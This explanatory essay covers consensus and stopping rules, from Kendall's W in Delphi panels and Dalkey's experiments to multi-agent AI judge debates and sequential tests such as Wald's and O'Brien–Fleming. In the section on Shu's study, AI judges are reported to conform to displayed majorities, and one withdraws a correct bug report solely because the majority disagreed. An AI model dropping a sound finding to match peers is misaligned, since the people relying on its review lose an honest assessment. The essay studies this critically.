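In *The development of a performance evaluation index system*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate indicators for judging the performance of China's disease-control centers. They decided beforehand to stop when W was statistically significant (p < 0.05) and the coefficient of variation was below 0.25. Twenty experts gave valid answers in each round. W was 0.19 in the first round and 0.20 in the second, with p below 0.001 both times. The panel met the condition on W in the first round, so the study continued only because of the coefficient of variation.

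Sun and colleagues acknowledge that 0.20 is far from 1 and may indicate poor consistency, but they argue that researchers should rely on the significance test when there are more than seven indicators. They cite similar studies with low but significant values, which shows that the practice is common. However, having more indicators makes weak agreement easier to detect without making it any stronger.

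### Deleting items can raise or lower W

Delphi organizers often remove items between rounds, which changes W even if nobody changes their mind. In the engineer's example, all three judges ranked version D last. If she deletes D and keeps the other versions in each judge's order, W falls from 0.78 to 0.44, because D was the only version that all three judges ranked in the same place. If she deletes B instead, W rises to 1, because all three judges put A ahead of C and C ahead of D.

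Luo and colleagues cut their list from 39 detailed indicators to 25. They deleted nine, merged twelve into five and added two, so only 18 of the originals remained as separate items. Their rule was to delete indicators that scored low on importance or had widely scattered ratings. Removing an indicator that everyone rated low tends to reduce W, and removing one that divided the panel tends to increase it. The fall in W from 0.277 to 0.187 may therefore reflect weaker agreement, the new list, or both. Recalculating W in both rounds for only the unchanged indicators would have helped separate these explanations. Schmidt's procedure largely avoids the problem because the experts shorten the list before they start ranking it.

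Grouping the items differently can have an equally large effect. In *Key indicators for appraising adolescent sexual and reproductive health in South Asia* (2020), agreement was very weak across individual indicators, but W was 0.85 within the category on parental connection and regulation and 0.71 within the behavioral category. Experts can agree on the order within each topic and still disagree about which topic matters most. Some of the high values may also be partly due to chance, because W varies more when there are few items to rank, and some of the study's subcategories contained only one item.

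### Camps, top places and ratings

A low W can mean that the judges have no common view or that they have two opposed ones. Suppose six of the engineer's ten judges rank the versions A, B, C, D and the other four rank them D, C, B, A. The totals are 22, 24, 26 and 28, and W is 0.04, which is lower than the 0.10 that random rankings would give on average, although W within each camp is 1. The engineer could find the camps by calculating the correlation between each pair of judges, which would be 1 for judges in the same camp and −1 for judges in different camps. Another round would be of little use if each camp had already considered the other's reasons. If nine judges gave the same order and only one gave the opposite order, W would still be just 0.64, which is below Schmidt's level for strong agreement.

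W also gives no special weight to the top of the list. If a large panel agreed on the best two of ten items and ranked the other eight at random, W would be about 0.49. It would be the same if the panel agreed only on the worst two, though that would be much less useful to an organizer who needs a shortlist.

When judges give ratings, W uses only the order of each judge's scores. If one judge gives three answers 5, 4 and 3 points and another gives them 3, 2 and 1, W is 1, although the judges are two points apart on every answer. Krippendorff's alpha takes such differences into account:

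1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For scores like these, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. The observed disagreement is 4, the same as for pairs drawn at random from all six ratings, so alpha is 0. Alpha is useful when the score itself matters, for example when an answer needs at least 4 points to pass. It also works with any number of judges and with missing ratings.

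Neither coefficient works well when almost all the ratings are the same. In Sun and colleagues' study, the experts largely agreed that the indicators were important, with an average importance score above 4.5 out of 5. The low W may partly reflect small differences in how they ordered these highly rated items. Percentages or a measure of spread would describe this agreement better.

The stopping rule in *Developing the quality evaluation index system of digital textbooks for physical education* (2026) has the same problem. The plan was to stop when W exceeded 0.7 and every remaining indicator had an average of at least 4 out of 5 and a coefficient of variation below 0.25. The last two conditions favor a list of similar high scores, which leaves little difference between indicators for W to measure. If every expert gave every indicator 5 points, W would be 0 without the correction for ties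 and impossible to calculate with it.

### When AI judges rank several answers

An engineer who wants to merge the best version needs to know whether the judges agree on first place. Suppose ten AI judges rank ten versions. They agree on places three to ten, but five rank A first and B second, while the other five reverse them. W is 0.99 even though the judges are evenly split on which version is best. She should also count the first-place votes.

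W is more useful for checking a judging setup over many tasks. If three models rank four answers to each of 200 questions, the engineer can calculate W for each question and compare the average with 0.33, the average expected from random rankings. An average close to 0.33 suggests that the instructions are vague, that the answers are about equally good, or that the models have different standards. Reading some of the rankings and the models' reasons for them would help her find out which.

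Adding judges until W becomes significant would not solve any of these problems. With four answers, a W of 0.05 becomes significant once there are 53 judges, even though the average correlation between their rankings is only about 0.03. The test also assumes that the judges rank independently, and repeated runs of one model may not be independent.

Missing rankings can also distort the result. The R function drops any item that at least one judge didn't rank, so if one model doesn't rank version D, the function calculates W for the whole panel without D. In the example with three judges, dropping D would lower W from 0.78 to 0.44.

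A high W can come from a shared mistake. If all the judges saw the versions in the same order and favored whichever came first, they would agree closely for a reason unrelated to the code. The engineer can shuffle the order for each judge, but she still needs reference labels to find out whether their top choices are good.

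## Is a panel that has stopped changing its mind right?

An organizer can check whether a stable panel is right only by asking it questions with known answers. *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a series of experiments with such questions that Dalkey and his colleagues ran at RAND in 1968.

The researchers paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate the kind of figures found in an almanac, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make a guess. The 14 groups had 11 to 30 people each, and a group usually answered 20 questions. Between rounds the researchers gave the usual Delphi feedback, in this case the median and the range of the middle half of the estimates. They took the median as the group's answer.

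First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The spread narrowed sharply in the second round, but the medians improved much less. The median moved closer to the truth on 89 of 220 questions, stayed the same on 80 and moved further away on 51, so it improved 64% of the time when it moved. Dalkey also compared the error on each question with the spread of its answers. The error was larger relative to the spread in the second round, and he concluded that there had been "too much convergence". Treating the narrower spread as a measure of precision would have led to overconfidence.

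A panel can come to agree without its median becoming more accurate, because people can move toward the median without changing it. Suppose five people estimate 10, 20, 30, 60 and 100, and the truth is 50. If everyone moves to the median of 30, they agree perfectly, but the median is still off by 20. In Dalkey's data, students' answers shifted strongly toward the median and only weakly toward the truth. The medians still improved on balance, partly because the students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate. When the others moved toward the middle, the group's average shifted toward the holdouts' answers.

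A second round was least useful when the group's first answer was already close to the truth, because most changes then made it worse. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round for such questions if an organizer could identify them, and he found two clues in how closely the first-round answers agreed and how confident the students were. When their answers were close together and they rated their confidence highly, the group's typical error was about 15%. When they were equally confident but their answers were widely scattered, the group was typically wrong by a factor of nearly five. Each figure comes from only about a dozen questions.

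Dalkey also tested whether people improve just by thinking again. Two groups answered 20 questions a second time without seeing anyone else's answers. One group's medians improved on nine questions and worsened on nine, and the other's improved on four and worsened on seven. In a comparison group that saw the medians, they improved on eight and worsened on five. With 20 questions per group, the difference could easily be due to chance, though Dalkey thought it clearly showed the value of feedback.

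The evidence on whether further rounds help is mixed. In one four-round experiment, Dalkey's groups were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. In another, giving people one another's reasons did not make the answers more accurate. In a 1986 study of Delphi rounds, Erffmeyer, Erffmeyer and Lane found that quality improved up to the fourth round and then leveled off. An organizer can't assume that the number of rounds that worked best in one study will suit another panel.

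### Does feedback manufacture agreement?

In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) argued that Delphi's consensus was an artifact of its procedure. An organizer who sends back the median after the first round is in effect telling panelists which answer will count as correct, so only the first-round opinions are independent. Only panelists who disagree with the median have to justify themselves, so the procedure ends up "rewarding conformity and effectively penalizing individuality".

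Sackman compared Delphi with an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in the 1930s. People in a completely dark room looked at a point of light and estimated how far it moved. The light was fixed, but a fixed light appears to drift when there is nothing to compare it with. When people heard one another's estimates, their own soon converged. A group that settled on three inches would have passed any test of agreement or stability, even though the correct answer was zero.

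He also cited a 1938 study by Douglas McGregor, who asked 246 people to forecast the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. Without any information, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then showed the same people past membership figures that he had multiplied by five, and the range shrank to between 160,000 and 180,000. Another group saw the true figures, and the middle half of its forecasts ran from 33,000 to 38,000. In proportion, the misled group agreed as closely as the correctly informed one. The study shows that a narrow range is little evidence of accuracy, but it is weaker evidence against Delphi, because people have more reason to trust what look like official statistics than the median of other people's guesses.

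According to *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978), Olaf Helmer defended Delphi, calling the report a "singularly vituperative attack" based on misconceptions, and a journal devoted a whole issue to responses. But Helmer conceded that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that the method needed more research.

Their best answer is the record on questions that can be checked. The last medians of Dalkey's panels were somewhat better than the first, which we wouldn't expect if feedback only created agreement. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright reviewed later experiments and found that Delphi groups did better than statistical groups, whose members' answers are pooled without interaction, in 12 studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and Rowe and Wright caution that laboratory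 versions of Delphi differ from the original method. Still, feedback seems to improve the answer modestly, though Sackman was right that the agreement it produces is a poor measure of that improvement.

### A stopping rule for AI panels

Designers of AI panel discussions have their own ways of stopping early. The simplest is to stop as soon as every judge gives the same answer. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proposed a more elaborate rule, which tests for stability across a whole set of questions:

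1. Seven AI judges answer every question separately. They then read the discussion so far and answer again, for at most ten rounds.
2. After each round, a program counts how many of the seven judges got each question right, which gives a number from 0 to 7 for every question.
3. The program fits a curve to these counts.
4. It measures how far the curve has moved since the previous round.
5. The discussion ends when the movement stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

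The curve in step 3 is a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions. If the judges were independent and all the questions equally hard, the counts would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in seven tosses of a coin. A Beta-Binomial distribution allows the chance of a correct verdict to vary. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Combining two of these distributions allows the curve to have two peaks, for example one for questions that nearly every judge gets right and one for questions that nearly every judge gets wrong:

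S ~ w × BB(7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × BB(7, α₂, β₂)

Here S is the number of correct judges, and w is the weight of the first distribution.

The measure of movement in step 4 is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = max |F_new(ψ) − F_old(ψ)|

F(ψ) is the estimated proportion of cases in which a judge's chance of being right is ψ or lower. Suppose the program estimates that this chance was 50% or lower in 40% of cases in round three and in 43% of cases in round four. The gap between the two rounds at ψ = 0.5 is then 0.03. D is the largest such gap at any value of ψ.

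The limit of 0.05 is a distance, not a p-value. It works like the margin in an equivalence test, but without a confidence interval to account for uncertainty about the change.

Requiring two quiet rounds guards against a temporary lull. On one set of questions about images, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell below the limit by round three, rose above it again, and stayed below it only from round six. A lower limit also takes more rounds to reach. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of answers from which the judge must pick the better one, Gemini's panels stopped after four rounds with a limit of 0.20 and after six with 0.05, and used all ten with 0.01.

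Across six sets of questions and several models, the panels stopped after two to eight rounds. Their accuracy was at most 1.03 percentage points below what they reached after ten rounds, and usually within half a point. Someone who would otherwise run ten rounds could therefore skip two to eight of them with little loss of accuracy.

### What the rule cannot detect

On JudgeBench, Hu and colleagues found that by round two the members of most panels were either all correct or all wrong. After that the counts barely change, so the program stops whether the panels are good or bad. It stopped Gemma 3 4B, a small model, after five rounds at 56.5% accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%.

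The rule as written also needs the reference labels, because it counts correct verdicts. An engineer who already knew whether a login change was safe wouldn't need a panel. The curve also describes a whole set of questions, so the rule gives one stopping point for all of them and can't show whether the panel should discuss this particular change for another round.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they can in the tests for expert panels. If every member of 30 panels switched from right to wrong while every member of 30 others switched from wrong to right, the distance would be zero.

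The engineer could still use the rule on past changes whose outcomes she knows. If her panels usually settled within five rounds, she could cap new panels at five. The cap would have a better basis than custom, as long as the new changes resembled the old ones. Alternatively, she could count votes to merge instead of correct votes. She would then need no reference labels, but she would measure only whether the votes had settled.

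### One exchange removes most of the disagreement

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) followed a panel of seven AI judges, each from a different company, as they assessed 600 pieces of code. Other AI models had written the code to solve problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two standard collections of programming tasks. Shu ran each program against a full set of tests to determine whether it was correct.

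The judges first gave their verdicts without seeing anyone else's. In each of three further rounds, they saw the other six judges' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of each judge's reasoning. As in a Delphi study, the judges were anonymous to one another. The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Unanimous panels | Panels split 4–3 | Individual verdicts changed | Majority correct |
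|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Nearly all the convergence happened in the first exchange. Accuracy rose by two programs, which could easily be chance. About 240 changed verdicts were enough to make the panels almost unanimous, because most of the split panels had only one or two dissenters. The average change of 11.8% is within the 15% limit that Scheibe and his co-authors set for stability in their Delphi study. An organizer who applied that limit to the average panel would have called it stable during the exchange that removed its disagreement.

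Before the exchange, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and eight of those verdicts were unanimous. After three rounds it was wrong about 22, all unanimously. Shu emphasizes that two-thirds of the original errors had come with visible dissent. But about 60% of all panels were split at that point, and the majority was wrong in 9% of them, compared with 7% of the unanimous panels, so dissent alone was a weak warning. After three rounds, 7.6% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. Unanimity was therefore almost as reliable as before, but it had become too common to help anyone choose which programs to check.

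Close votes were a much better warning that the majority was wrong. In the first round on all 600 programs, the majority was right in 65.3% of the 98 panels that split 4–3 and in 85.5% of the rest. But after two exchanges, none of the 291 panels that Shu could still follow was split 4–3.

On mathematics problems, discussion did make unanimity less reliable. In a smaller test with 141 answers, the share of unanimous panels rose from 73.8% to 97.2% after one exchange, and the number that were unanimous but wrong rose from one to seven. About 1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong before the exchange and 5% afterwards.

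### Why the judges converged

Shu repeated the first exchange under different conditions to find out what had changed the judges' minds. The table covers the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every condition. The last two percentages are calculated from the shares of the increase that Shu reports.

| What the judges received before answering again | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first verdicts) | 43.2% |
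| A request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Asking the judges to look again, with no information about their peers, produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity. Showing them the other judges' reasons as well as their verdicts added 4.3 points over showing the verdicts alone, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 8.1. Persuasion by argument therefore explains little of the convergence in this experiment. However, each judge saw only the first 400 characters of another's reasoning, so a flaw that takes a page to explain might not have come across.

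The evidence for conformity is suggestive. In the real exchange, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved toward the majority that the judge had seen, but the same pattern would appear if lone dissenters were correcting their own slips. The random verdicts should help separate these explanations, and 89.5% of the changes there also followed the displayed majority. Shu interprets this as judges following noise. However, the random verdicts were "correct" 82% of the time, so about 99% of the displays that were not tied had a majority for "correct". Judges who became more lenient on a second look would have produced a similar result. Random verdicts split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" would have been a better test.

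At least one judge clearly gave way to the majority. It had found a real bug but withdrew its objection, writing "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation", and gave no reason based on the code. Models also changed their verdicts at very different rates, from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. Ranking the models by this rate gave almost the same order whether the peers' verdicts were real or random, so a model that often changes its verdict probably does so for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its peers' arguments.

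### The hard cases dropped out

Shu began with 600 programs but could follow only 291 through all three exchanges, because Shu dropped a program from later rounds whenever a judge's reply contained no readable verdict. The 277 programs dropped after the first exchange were harder than the rest. Before that exchange, panels had split 4–3 on 31.1% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.7% of the others. The majority had been right about 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others.

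This resembles dissenting panelists leaving a Delphi study. Comparing all 600 programs before the exchange with only those that remained afterwards would show unanimity rising from 25.0% to 93.8%, but about 13 points of that increase would come from losing the contested programs. Shu avoided this error by comparing the same programs throughout, so the results mostly describe easy code.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 removals. When Shu analyzed only the other six judges, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% after one exchange, so the convergence doesn't depend on one erratic model. But the six-judge analysis covers 298 programs, only seven more than before, so it still leaves out the hard cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show how discussion affects the programs that divide a panel most, which are the ones an engineer would most want a panel to discuss.

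### Does discussion beat a vote?

Discussion looks better in other experiments. The table shows Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy in Hu and colleagues' study and the round in which their rule stopped the discussion.

| Set of questions | Majority vote, no discussion | After 3 rounds | When the rule stopped | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (plausibility of statements about sport) | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% (round 4) | 82.3% |
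| JudgeBench (better of two answers) | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.7% (round 6) | 68.1% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.3% (round 5) | 81.8% |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 72.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% (round 5) | 74.3% |
| MLLM-Judge (images) | 68.0% | 68.2% | 68.6% (round 5) | 69.3% |
| JudgeAnything (images) | 83.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% (round 8) | 85.7% |

Accuracy was higher after ten rounds than after three on every set, although each figure has a margin of error of two to six points, so no single row proves much. Du and colleagues also found that accuracy on arithmetic rose for about four rounds. Still, most of the gain in the table came by round three. Compared with a fixed three rounds, the stopping rule used one to five more rounds and raised accuracy by 0.03 to 0.61 points.

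Gemini was also the model that benefited most consistently from discussion. Hu and colleagues compared discussion with a simple majority vote in 22 combinations of model and question set. Discussion did better in 15, voting did better in six, and they tied in one. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% on BIG-Bench by voting and 74.0% after discussion, a loss far too large to blame on chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that discussion adds little on easy questions where the judges mostly agree from the start, which fits Dalkey's finding about groups that are already close to the truth. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4% by voting and 58.5% after discussion on TruthfulQA, where it had plenty of room to improve. These models are small or older, and far weaker than the best available in late 2026.

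*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effects of discussion and voting. According to Shu, the paper found that voting explains most of the gains that other researchers had credited to discussion. Many systems use both discussion and voting, so comparing them with a single model credits discussion with the benefit of pooling several answers.

A simple model shows why discussion may not improve on a vote. Suppose five of seven judges are right, and in each round every judge copies the verdict of a randomly chosen colleague. On average, the number of correct judges stays at five. The panel eventually becomes unanimous, with a five-in-seven chance (71%) of being right, whereas a majority vote at the start would have been right. If every judge instead adopted the majority's verdict, the panel would become unanimously right, but it would only match the vote. Discussion can do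 better than voting only if judges with the right answer win over more colleagues than expected from their numbers alone.

Hu and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that discussion beats an initial vote. They assume that at least one judge starts with the right understanding of the question and that this judge's answer shifts the others toward the truth. They also treat a majority vote as about as accurate as the average judge, which leaves out the main benefit of voting when judges are independent. If seven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time. The proof therefore supports the claim that discussion can improve the average judge, but the six losses in their own results show that this may not be enough to beat a vote.

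### Record the first verdicts

The engineer should save each judge's verdict and reasons before any judge sees another's or is asked to reconsider. In Shu's experiment, a second look was enough to remove most of the disagreement. Saving them requires no extra judgments, because the judges have to give a first verdict anyway.

She can use the first verdicts to decide where to focus her checking. Shu tried a check that ran only a fixed fifth of the tests on each program, and let its result replace one judge's vote. One vote can change the majority of a seven-member panel only if the panel is split 4–3. Before the exchange, the check changed the majority verdict on two programs, and corrected it both times. After the exchange, it changed none. Two programs are too few to show how useful the check is, but on any panel with no close votes left, even a perfect check has no effect if it counts as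 only one vote.

She could instead let the check overrule the panel, but she would need a way to decide when it should. When Shu let the test result overrule any panel after the discussion, it reversed three verdicts, one of them correctly. Shu also describes a 2026 study by He and colleagues in which an AI model read the whole discussion and decided whether to overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right, compared with 81.2% for a more cautious program that He and colleagues had trained for the purpose.

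The engineer can still let her judges discuss their verdicts. If the ten judges start at 6 to 4 and end at 10 to 0, she can read what the four dissenters wrote when they changed their minds. A dissenter who reran the login test and saw it pass has added evidence, but if a dissenter mentions only that most colleagues approved, the engineer should keep treating that judge's original objection as unanswered.

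She can also test whether discussion helps her own panels by comparing the majority before and after on changes whose outcomes are known. She would need at least six majorities to switch, all to the right answer, before an exact McNemar test gave a p-value below 0.05. In Shu's cohort, two of 291 majorities switched. At that rate, she would need about 870 changes with known outcomes to get six switches.

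## How can one check after every judgment and still trust the result?

An ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if the engineer checks the results once, at a sample size she fixed in advance. She will want to watch the count as fresh judges assess her login change and stop once the answer looks clear, but then the stated error rate no longer holds.

Suppose that comparable judges are in fact evenly divided over the change. The engineer collects verdicts in batches of 100, and after each batch she tests at the 5% level whether the split so far differs from 50–50. With a single test, she has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that judges lean one way. If she tests after each of five batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published tables of this effect in 1969, and Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical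 trials and stopping rules*, gave a short version for doctors:

| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The figures are for normally distributed measurements, but other kinds of data give broadly similar ones. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) produced 37.6% for 100 looks. Some guides give higher figures. *The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)*, for example, gives 23% for five looks, which is correct for five tests on separate sets of data (1 − 0.95⁵). Successive looks at one growing set share much of their data, so their false alarms tend to coincide and the overall rate is lower.

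In the last row of the table, more data don't help, although they usually do. Each time the engineer's total grows tenfold, the earlier votes make up only a tenth of it, so the test has an almost fresh chance to give a false alarm. If she never has to stop, there is no limit to the number of these chances. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on website experiments, also simulated a more careful user, who stops only if the result is significant and a standard calculation shows that the sample is large enough. With 10,000 observations, the false alarm rate was still more than twice the stated 5%.

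Pocock surveyed the organizers of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analyzed their results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none and six relied on repeated significance tests.

### Wald's test for yes/no verdicts

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, called his method the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two specific hypotheses.

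Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, whether the login change is safe or unsafe. A judge then votes to merge with probability 0.7 if the change is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. Each vote to merge multiplies the odds that the change is safe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote against multiplies them by 3/7. A vote on one side cancels a vote on the other, so only the lead matters. If the odds start out even, they become:

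odds = (7/3)^(votes to merge − votes against)

To find the boundary, suppose the engineer accepts a 5% chance of approving an unsafe change and a 5% chance of rejecting a safe one. Now consider every sequence of votes that ends with odds of at least 19. Each of these sequences is at least 19 times as probable for a safe change as for an unsafe one. So if they lead her to approve 95% of safe changes, they lead her to approve at most 95/19, or 5%, of unsafe ones. In general, if α is the rate of wrong approvals and β the rate of wrong rejections, Wald's boundaries are:

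approve at (1 − β)/α, reject at β/(1 − α)

Here the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. A lead of three votes gives odds of 12.7, which is too low, and a lead of four gives 29.6, so the engineer keeps asking judges until one side is four votes ahead.

Because votes come in whole numbers, she overshoots the boundary and makes fewer errors than she planned for. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives exact formulas for a rule of this kind. The chance of error is 1/(1 + 29.6), or 3.3%. Each vote adds an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the correct side's lead. When the voting stops, that lead is 4 in 96.7% of cases and −4 in the other 3.3%, which averages 3.74. The engineer therefore needs 3.74/0.4, or about 9.3 votes, on average.

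A majority vote needs a panel of 19 to reach the same error rate, so Wald's test halves the average number of votes. It saves votes when the first few judges agree. About a quarter of the time, the first four are unanimous and the engineer can stop there, but she needs 20 votes or more about 7% of the time.

Her own ten judges split 6 to 4, a lead of two, which gives odds of 5.4 to 1, so she would ask more judges. The odds would be the same at 2 to 0 or at 51 to 49. That is correct under the assumptions, but it should make her doubt them. If judges were right 70% of the time, fewer than one in ten thousand panels of 100 would split as closely as 51 to 49.

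If the judges are right only 60% of the time, less often than the engineer assumed, stopping at a lead of four gives her an error rate of 16.5%, five times what she expects. To keep it below 5%, she would need a lead of eight, which takes an average of 37 votes. She can estimate the judges' accuracy from past changes that have reference labels. The calculation also fails if the judges share blind spots, because a vote that repeats another judge's mistake should count for less than the full factor of 7/3.

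### The fewest votes on average

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that, under these conditions, any test with error rates as low as Wald's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

Pabbaraju and colleagues found an elementary proof for yes/no observations. It uses a grid on which each vote to merge moves a counter one step right and each vote against moves it one step down. Any stopping rule marks each square "approve", "reject" or "continue". They take an arbitrary rule and change its squares a few at a time until it becomes one that stops at a fixed lead. They choose the lead according to how heavily votes are weighted relative to errors, and show that the weighted total of errors and votes ends up no higher than it started, apart from an amount they can make as small as they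 like.

*Testing randomness* (2019) states that the theorem requires the observations to be independent and follow the same distribution, and that each hypothesis must specify that distribution completely. Without independence, fixed boundaries are generally no longer the best choice, according to *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026).

The theorem also covers only cases where one of the two hypotheses is true. If the truth lies between them, another rule may need fewer observations. *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) calls finding that rule the modified Kiefer–Weiss problem. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that one reason clinical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test is that a trial might go on forever when the truth lies between the hypotheses. With independent votes, the test always ends eventually,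 and the wait is often tolerable. If judges are evenly divided over the login change, it takes 16 votes on average for one side to get four ahead. But to distinguish judges who are right 55% of the time from judges who are wrong 55% of the time, the engineer needs a lead of 15, which takes an average of 136 votes if one of the hypotheses is true and 225 if the judges are evenly divided.

### Judgments that arrive in batches

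Researchers often can't check the results after every observation. In a cancer trial, a tumor may take weeks to respond, and the organizers meet only two or three times a year. An engineer who sends a change to 100 judges overnight sees all the results at once. Group-sequential designs suit these cases. The researcher plans how many times to check the results and makes each test strict enough to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

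Pocock's version uses the same level at every look: 2.21% with three looks, 1.58% with five and 1.06% with ten. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a different schedule, in which the test is very strict at the first look and nearly ordinary at the last. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial on when to start dialysis in intensive care, uses the O'Brien-Fleming schedule with looks after 90, 180 and 270 deaths. The table shows both schedules and how many votes for one side the engineer would need if she applied them to three batches of 100.

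| Votes so far | Pocock's level | Votes needed | O'Brien–Fleming level in the dialysis trial | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.21% | 62 | 0.15% | 66 |
| 200 | 2.21% | 117 | 1.81% | 117 |
| 300 | 2.21% | 170 | 4.37% | 168 |

A single ordinary test after 300 votes would require 167 votes for one option. The O'Brien–Fleming schedule gives the engineer two chances to stop early, and its final test is almost as easy to pass. The dialysis researchers also needed only a few more patients. They planned for 560, compared with 546 for a trial with a single analysis and the same chance of detecting a difference.

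Pocock illustrated his schedule with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. After the last of five analyses, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.039, which is above the schedule's cutoff of 0.0158, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. He also advised some secrecy about interim results, because investigators who see them may treat later patients differently. For the same reason, the engineer shouldn't show new judges the running count.

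Both schedules require the researcher to fix the looks beforehand. In 1983 Lan and DeMets introduced a more flexible method called alpha spending. The researcher decides in advance how much of the 5% risk of a false positive she may have used by each stage of the study. If she allocates it in proportion to the data, a first look after 90 of 300 planned votes can use 1.5 percentage points, and a second look after 180 votes can use another 1.5. She doesn't need to fix the number or dates of the looks, but their timing can't depend on the results so far. She also needs a planned total to know what fraction of the data she has collected.

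Adoption was slow, and *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes two decades of debate over which schedule was best. Most trial statisticians came to favor strict early tests only around the late 1990s, and American and European regulators endorsed planned group-sequential designs in 1998.

### Why results look too good when a trial stops early

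A strict boundary limits false alarms, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate when the trial stops. A trial is most likely to cross the boundary when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as large in the trials that stopped early as in the others (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). For example, if the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, those that stopped early would show about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. After adjustment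 for the number of events, the gap did not differ significantly between trials that had used a formal stopping rule and those that had not.

Several statisticians objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), a set of letters to the journal *JAMA*. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor pointed out that the researchers had sorted trials by their results, putting those with lucky early data in one group and the rest in the other, which made a gap inevitable. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that leaving out the trials that stopped early would bias an average of all trials downward. This is a fair criticism of the 0.71 ratio. In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori noted that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the trials that stopped early with all trials together. At that ratio, a 20% reduction would look like 32% in a trial that stopped early.

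A simulation avoids the problem because the researcher knows the true effect. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of about 500 patients, assuming that half of all new drugs do nothing. About 47,000 trials stopped early because they crossed an O'Brien–Fleming boundary at their single interim look. Their median observed risk reduction was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. Among trials of the same kind that ran to completion and found a significant benefit, the medians were 32% and 27%. Selecting significant results therefore exaggerates benefits even without early stopping, but stopping a small trial early makes the exaggeration much worse. In trials with over 9,000 patients that stopped early, the medians differed by only two percentage points.

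The same thing happens with votes. When the engineer stops at a lead of four, correct votes make up 77% of the total on average, although each judge is right only 70% of the time. This does no harm if she only wants to decide whether to merge. If she reports the share of votes as an estimate of what other judges would say, she should correct it. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming wrote in the same set of letters that methods for such corrections exist but that researchers use them too rarely.

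### Does the reason for stopping matter?

So far, the engineer has had to adjust her test for every look she takes. Many Bayesian statisticians think this is a mistake, because her plans for stopping can't change the evidence in the votes. This view is called the stopping rule principle.

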